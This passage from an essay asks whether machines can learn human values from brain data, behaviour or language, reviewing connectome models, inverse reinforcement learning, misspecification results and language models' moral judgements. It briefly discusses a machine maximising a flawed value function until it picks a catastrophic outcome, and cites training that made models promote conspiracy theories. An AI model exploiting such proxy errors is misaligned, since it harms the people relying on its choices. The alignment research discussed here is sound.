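The worm gives the best indication of how useful such a map is, because biologists have had the worm's map for four decades and still can't predict everything the animal will do. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring would suggest, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse, and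 the map doesn't show these routes.

The fly has given more encouraging results. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of the fly's whole brain from its connectome and from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They treated every neuron as a very simple unit that fires when its input passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. The model maps how sugar leads to feeding, which might be the beginning of a map of what a fly wants. But it doesn't include hunger, and a real fly that has just eaten behaves differently.

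Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system. The connectome leaves out some of what the model needed, such as how strongly each type of connection acts, so they assumed that the circuit's purpose is to detect motion and adjusted the unknown quantities until the model did this well. The model's neurons then behaved much like real ones, in agreement with 26 earlier studies. This method depended on knowing the circuit's purpose in advance. Someone trying to find out a person's values would not have that knowledge, because the purpose is what they would be trying to find.

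Whole brain emulation would go further and reproduce everything a particular brain does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, divides the work into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring and building models that run. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, as the worm shows. Nobody has yet combined all three into a model that reproduces the full behaviour of any animal, and researchers would have to emulate a mouse before a person. Running an emulated person until they reach a moral verdict therefore remains a thought experiment.

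### Models that predict responses

A model can also predict a brain's activity without copying its parts. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts people's fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people. According to *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* (Dolan, 2026), Concept2Brain takes a photograph or written description of, for example, an alligator and generates artificial EEG recordings that resemble real ones.

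Such models could save neuroscientists a lot of time by letting them try an experiment on the model before scanning anyone. But they have no labels for preferences. If Ines, who is undecided about eating pork, watched a film about a slaughterhouse, a model like TRIBE v2 could predict the activity in her visual and auditory areas, and perhaps in the regions that respond when something important is at stake. Nobody could learn from that prediction whether she will give up pork, let alone whether she should. To infer her preference from the predicted activity, a researcher would need a second model, trained on examples in which somebody had already decided what the person preferred.

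### Testing the methods on a microchip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether perfect recordings would be enough for neuroscientists to work out how a system functions. It used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors that powered early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. Engineers understand this chip completely. Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor as the chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as its behaviours. They could observe every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with neurons.

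They then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. To imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations that one game needs and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specifically responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

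Other methods misled in other ways. The activity of some transistors depended closely on the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to features of a picture, but those transistors have no special role in brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings. A technique for finding the main patterns in a large set of signals correctly picked out the chip's clock, which is important. But none of the methods led to an engineer's explanation, in which the chip fetches an instruction, moves numbers between small stores called registers and sends them through a unit that does arithmetic.

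The experiment is a warning to anyone who hopes to locate a person's honesty by seeing which brain region is active when they tell the truth. But there are several good replies to it. Running a video game is very complicated for a chip, and experimenters who could choose their own programs might start with one that only adds two numbers. Brains also differ from chips in that neighbouring neurons often do related work and losing one rarely matters, so studies of brain damage may be more informative than studies of damaged transistors.

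Methods have also improved, at least for artificial networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They worked out that the network turned each number into a set of waves and combined them using trigonometry. To confirm this, they removed the waves that should be essential if they were right, and this ruined the network's answers. Removing the rest of the signal instead did not. This is the kind of explanation Jonas and Kording were looking for, and it was found in a network that nobody had designed by hand.

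More training data is another possible remedy. Researchers don't have to explain how a brain works if they can train a decoder on enough examples of brain activity paired with its meaning. This has worked for speech and movement, where researchers know which word a person was trying to say or which way they were trying to move a cursor. Nanda and colleagues had the same advantage because they knew their network was doing addition.

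Training a decoder for what people ultimately value would be difficult because researchers would have to find recordings from many brains labelled with the correct values. The labels could come from questionnaires, choices, or what people say after long reflection, and the decoder would learn any errors in them. Harada and Oseki's decoder learned that everyone prefers positive reviews because they labelled the data that way. If the religious man's congregation and his critics each labelled his brain recordings, the same recordings would produce two decoders, and each might be equally accurate by its own labels.

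### Consent and mental privacy

A machine that learns values from people's brains needs their permission, and for some signals permission is the only protection. Tang and colleagues (2023) used fMRI to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing, and found that participants could make the decoder much less accurate by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Nobody can suppress an error-related potential in that way. In an interview with Existential Hope, Zander warns that social networks could exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and he doubts that regulation alone will prevent it. The European Union's AI Act already bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. Consent is harder to arrange for the procedures that need everyone's brain,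 because the machine might leave out the values of anyone who refuses to be scanned.

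## Can value learning do without brain data?

A machine that could learn what people value from what they do and say would not need to scan their brains. Even if values are in brains, they leave traces outside them. For example, Marta wanted to stop smoking, and there is a receipt for the £200 course she bought. People learn about each other from traces like this, and rarely from brain recordings, so it seems possible that a machine could too.

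### Working backwards from behaviour

The main way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a person's behaviour optimal. Suppose the person always takes action 1. A reward function *R* fits if, for every other action *a*,

(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

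*P*₁ and *P*ₐ give the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ makes later rewards count for less. (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* is the total reward the person can expect from each state if they keep acting as they do now. The condition means that no other action would have given them a higher expected total.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward function of zero everywhere always passes this test. Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the functions that pass, the one that maximises

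(sum over states of the gap between the best action and the next best) − λ × (sum of the sizes of the rewards)

with a limit on how large any reward can be. The first part favours rewards that clearly explain the person's choices, and the second favours simple ones.

Suppose Marta can be at her desk or on the balcony where her colleagues smoke, and she always goes to the balcony and stays there. Her behaviour is optimal if the balcony's reward is at least as high as the desk's. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and λ at 0.5, the method assigns a reward of 1 to the balcony and −1 to the desk. With λ above 2, it assigns 0 to both. Neither result can show that she goes to the balcony against her better judgement, because the method assumes that she acts optimally.

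Ng and Russell recognised this as an important problem. Many later methods assume "noisy rationality", in which people take better actions more often but not always:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the total reward to expect after action *a*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 1 and the totals for two actions differ by 1, the person picks the better action 73% of the time. The formula allows for random slips but not for Ruth's habit of eating cake every evening while preferring salad. Since behaviour fits any reward function if the planner is strange enough, a learner has to assume something about the planner, and that assumption will always be partly wrong.

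### How much a wrong model of the person matters

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) has one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that a tiny error in a learner's model of a person can lead to a large error in what it infers they value. Suppose a heating dial runs from 0 to 1, and a single number θ represents how warm a person likes it. A learner sees the person choose 0.9 and infers that they like it warm. In fact they like it cold, but they are about a billion times more likely than the learner assumes to choose a setting in a minute range around 0.9. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk barely affects their behaviour overall, so the learner's model of them is almost perfect, but its estimate of θ is almost as wrong as it could be.

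Hong and colleagues proved that when actions vary continuously, such a demonstrator exists for any set of observations, however small the error in the model. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half the largest possible. But the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, and real people's biases are unlikely to do that.

The optimistic result covers people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their rewards. If θ* is the true value and θ̃ the inferred one, the average squared error satisfies

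E[(θ̃ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person acts and the learner's model of how they act, averaged over the situations they encounter. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to vanilla to switch to vanilla. If *c* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, and halving *D* halves this limit.

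Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model of the players became more accurate, its estimate of the reward improved steadily. However, the only reward it had to infer was the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, and assumed that only one reward function fits the data best.

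Later work has been less encouraging about what anyone can guarantee. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analysed how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended this analysis and criticised the use of squared distance to measure how close two reward functions are. For example, one reward function might give salad 0.01 and cake −0.01, and another the reverse. The squared distance between them is very small, but a machine that maximised the first would choose salad, while one that maximised the second would choose cake.

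Skalse and Abate used a distance that is zero only if two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. By this measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including noisy rationality, can guarantee a small error if the person departs from it even slightly. A slightly wrong discount rate is also enough to cause a large error. For example, suppose a reward function gives Marta 950 units of reward whenever she enters a café and takes away 1,000 at the next step. If she discounts by 0.95 per step, the later loss is worth 950 to her when she enters, so the two cancel and don't affect her behaviour. If she really discounts by 0.94, the loss is worth only 940, and each visit brings a net gain of 10. A learner that assumes 0.95 would treat the reward functions with and without these café rewards and losses as equivalent, although the one with them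 would make Marta strongly want to spend the day in cafés.

Nobody believes that people have reward functions like this, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange ones might avoid some of their results. But researchers would need to know something about what people value before the learning starts, to be sure they don't also rule out the person's real reward function.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for small mistakes. It proves that when a demonstrator is slightly wrong about the aim of a task, the learned reward works about as well in new surroundings as the demonstrator would, so the mistake carries over but doesn't grow. This is useful when a robot learns to stack boxes from a slightly careless worker, but it helps Marta less, because she wants a machine that can tell her mistakes from her aims.

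### The door she did not know was open

Some apparent preferences come from how a person sees the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who wants coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is open, so she buys coffee from a fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is open will conclude that she prefers fast food.

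The researchers turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, and some had light blue squares that a walker could pass through but might not notice. Four imaginary walkers differed in which goal they preferred and whether they noticed the passages. One program used their routes to infer only which goal they preferred, while a second also inferred whether they had noticed the passages. The researchers then asked 100 people the same questions.

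The hardest case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but hadn't noticed the passages, and so reached it in only one of three mazes. The first program inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The second correctly inferred pink, as did 70% of the people. Across all four walkers, the second program's answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.970, and the first program's at 0.757.

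With only four walkers, those figures are very uncertain. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the passages and would always go to their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. Outside a laboratory, observers have to work out themselves what a person might have misunderstood. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for government support because they don't know they are eligible. A machine with data only on who applied might infer that these people didn't want the money.

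### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect observer of behaviour would see only a small part of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had an opportunity to show it. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, feels the same. He can predict this because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

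De Font-Reaulx thinks that a machine could make the same kind of inference, because human values have a rational structure that generates new values from old ones. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, she will want the vaccine. If a machine sees her get vaccinated, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict that she will want to avoid a colleague who is coughing. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

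*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

where *r*(*o*) is the value that *o* has for its own sake, and Impact is the difference *o* makes to the expected value of each other outcome *x*ᵢ. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam and no flu 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Its impact is (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = 15. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0.

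This would help a machine handle new situations, including disasters that have never happened. Statistics about other people would be less useful in those situations. Spotify can predict which songs someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but nobody has collected people's reactions to an event that has never happened.

The argument is weakest on *r*(*o*), the terminal values, which the formula takes as given when it calculates the instrumental ones. Suppose two men always tell the truth and both believe that liars get caught. One cares about honesty for its own sake, and the other only wants to stay out of trouble. The formula can explain both men's behaviour with *r*(honesty) at zero. An observer could tell them apart only in a rare case where lying was safe. The difference would matter if a machine acting on their behalf could get away with anything.

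The formula also assumes that people's values follow from their beliefs and their more basic values. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone to smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe it is harmless, and leaves the question open. Marta is a harder case because her beliefs about smoking are true. Her cigarette has a large negative impact on outcomes she cares about, so either *r*(cigarette) is large enough to outweigh that or she is making a mistake, and we can't tell which from her values for other outcomes. De Font-Reaulx cites "overwhelming empirical support" from neuroscience for the idea that brains compute expected values in this way, but Hayden and Niv's doubts about such computations apply here too.

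### What language models know about human values

People also write about what they value, and language models learn from an enormous amount of that writing. The models' moral ratings are often very close to human averages. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), three open models rated how moral various actions were, and their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.91 and 0.98.

Larger models tend to do better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. The distance *D* between the models' preferences and people's fell with the number of parameters *S* roughly as

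*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to human preferences, so halving the distance took a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained only half of the variation between models.

Language models can closely match people's moral ratings on average and still differ from people in important ways. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that several models gave nearly the same moral ratings as people to a set of published scenarios. When the researchers changed the wording, the correlation weakened considerably, because the changes affected people's ratings and the models' differently. This suggests that the models relied partly on a scenario's resemblance to familiar text.

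Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one comparison, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character in these four cases correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But people did not think a doctor who reported the fraud wanted to help others any more than one who kept quiet, and they suspected the doctor who reported it of more hostility towards colleagues. All five models rated the doctor who reported it as wanting to help others more, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale.

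One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, gave almost the same character rating to a doctor who kept quiet as to one who went to the newspapers, yet its ratings still had a 0.92 correlation with people's. A high correlation across only four averages is weak evidence. Neither of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

Values also differ between people, which averages don't show. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with national surveys and found that some agreed well with moral opinion in many countries, while others had correlations that were near zero or negative. When Wu and Dreher gave their models descriptions of imaginary respondents, including age and sex, the ratings changed little. Knowing what most people think of smoking would tell a machine only a little about what Marta wants.

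### Values inside the models

Researchers can examine and change every number inside an open language model, which nobody can do with a brain. Much of the research on values in these models uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides.

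*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a direction in a model's internal activity for each of the ten values. Reducing these directions to two dimensions partly recovered Schwartz's circle, with a better match for his four broad groups of values than for all ten. *BACH-V* (2026) trained probes, which are simple decoders, to detect particular values in a model's activity. Altering the activity the probes identified changed how the model interpreted events and what it decided. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses a similar probe to track all ten values at each turn of a conversation.

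These are better results than anyone has obtained from people in scanners, but they concern a model's concepts of values. A model can represent chastity without caring about it, just as Marta can. The probes also learn from texts labelled by people or other models, so they inherit any mistakes in the labels. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a model can recognise which value a text expresses before asking whether it endorses or follows that value. *Value Entanglement* found that some models mix up different kinds of value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings, though real economic value was almost unrelated to people's moral ratings of the same sentences.

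### Was specifying values ever the hard part?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models should change people's minds about how hard it is to give a machine the right values. His post was about researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett distinguishes three problems:

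- getting a machine to understand human values
- specifying a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is
- getting a machine to care about that function.

Barnett argued that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, about as reliable as an average person's. He thought that later models would do this well enough to serve as a "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI thought machines would fail to understand them.

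He also argues that MIRI used to consider this a hard problem in its own right. Soares wrote in his paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Yudkowsky once described a person who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out. GPT-4 would know that the person didn't mean this.

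The usual reply is that MIRI was mainly worried about getting machines to care about human values. A machine could understand those values without acting on them. Soares has said that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, not in choosing the goal.

Recent experiments support the distinction between stating values and acting on them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their choices in dilemmas involving other values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with these changes. If models acted on values as people describe them, this correlation should have been high, because training on one value would mostly strengthen those with similar descriptions. Similarity between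 the models' internal activity when they applied the values had a correlation of 0.45, still well below the ceiling of about 0.89. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

None of this refutes Barnett, who had set the problem of caring aside. A better objection to his claim is that maximising a function can be dangerous even if the function is reliable in ordinary cases. Suppose one outcome in a million is terrible but a model rates it as wonderful. Someone who asks about a hundred outcomes will probably never notice. A machine that searches a billion outcomes for the highest score will find about a thousand of these errors and may well choose one. Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces had the same weakness.

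Barnett would answer that it is unreasonable to demand that a machine have much better judgement than a human, and that one with ordinary human judgement would at least know not to kill everyone. He treats Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as an ideal, not as the minimum needed for survival. This answer is fair if the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. I think he is right that a rough specification of human values turned out to be much easier to get than Soares's paper suggested, and getting it didn't require brain scans.

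A model that predicts people's present judgements has not idealised those judgements. A language model trained only on what slave-owners wrote before 1800 might have predicted their moral judgements very well, and its answers would have endorsed slavery. Researchers could ask a modern model what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was, and it would probably answer correctly. It could also guess what Ines would think of eating pork after years of reflection. Researchers could test such guesses over short periods by giving people new facts and checking whether they changed their minds as predicted. But there are no recorded answers for the end point of reflection to train on or test against, and someone would still have to decide which changes of mind count as improvements.

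### What brain data could add

Brain recordings would be most useful where behaviour and language leave it unclear whether someone has made a mistake. If the woman who bought fast food had walked past the unlocked building, a good enough recording might show whether she noticed the open door. In Marta's case, a recording might separate wanting from liking and show that she craves her afternoon cigarettes without enjoying them. Her behaviour doesn't reveal that, and she may not describe it accurately. EEG signals of surprise or error are an early, unreliable form of this evidence.

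Such evidence would improve the learner's model of the person, and Hong and colleagues found that a better model could also improve the inferred reward. The evidence would not settle whether Ruth's push towards cake was a temptation. In many cases it would also be easier to ask the person. The woman, for example, could say that she hadn't known about the door.

Asking doesn't work for wants that people neither show nor express. A brain recording may add little to what a talkative person who does as they please already reveals, but it could add a lot for a patient who is conscious but completely paralysed, or for anyone who has learned to hide what they want. Suppose the man who wishes he were not attracted to men has never told anyone or acted on the attraction. He may behave and talk exactly like a neighbour without it, so a machine that learned only from acts and words would treat the two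 men alike. A brain recording might reveal the difference, but he may have kept quiet because he doesn't want anybody to know.
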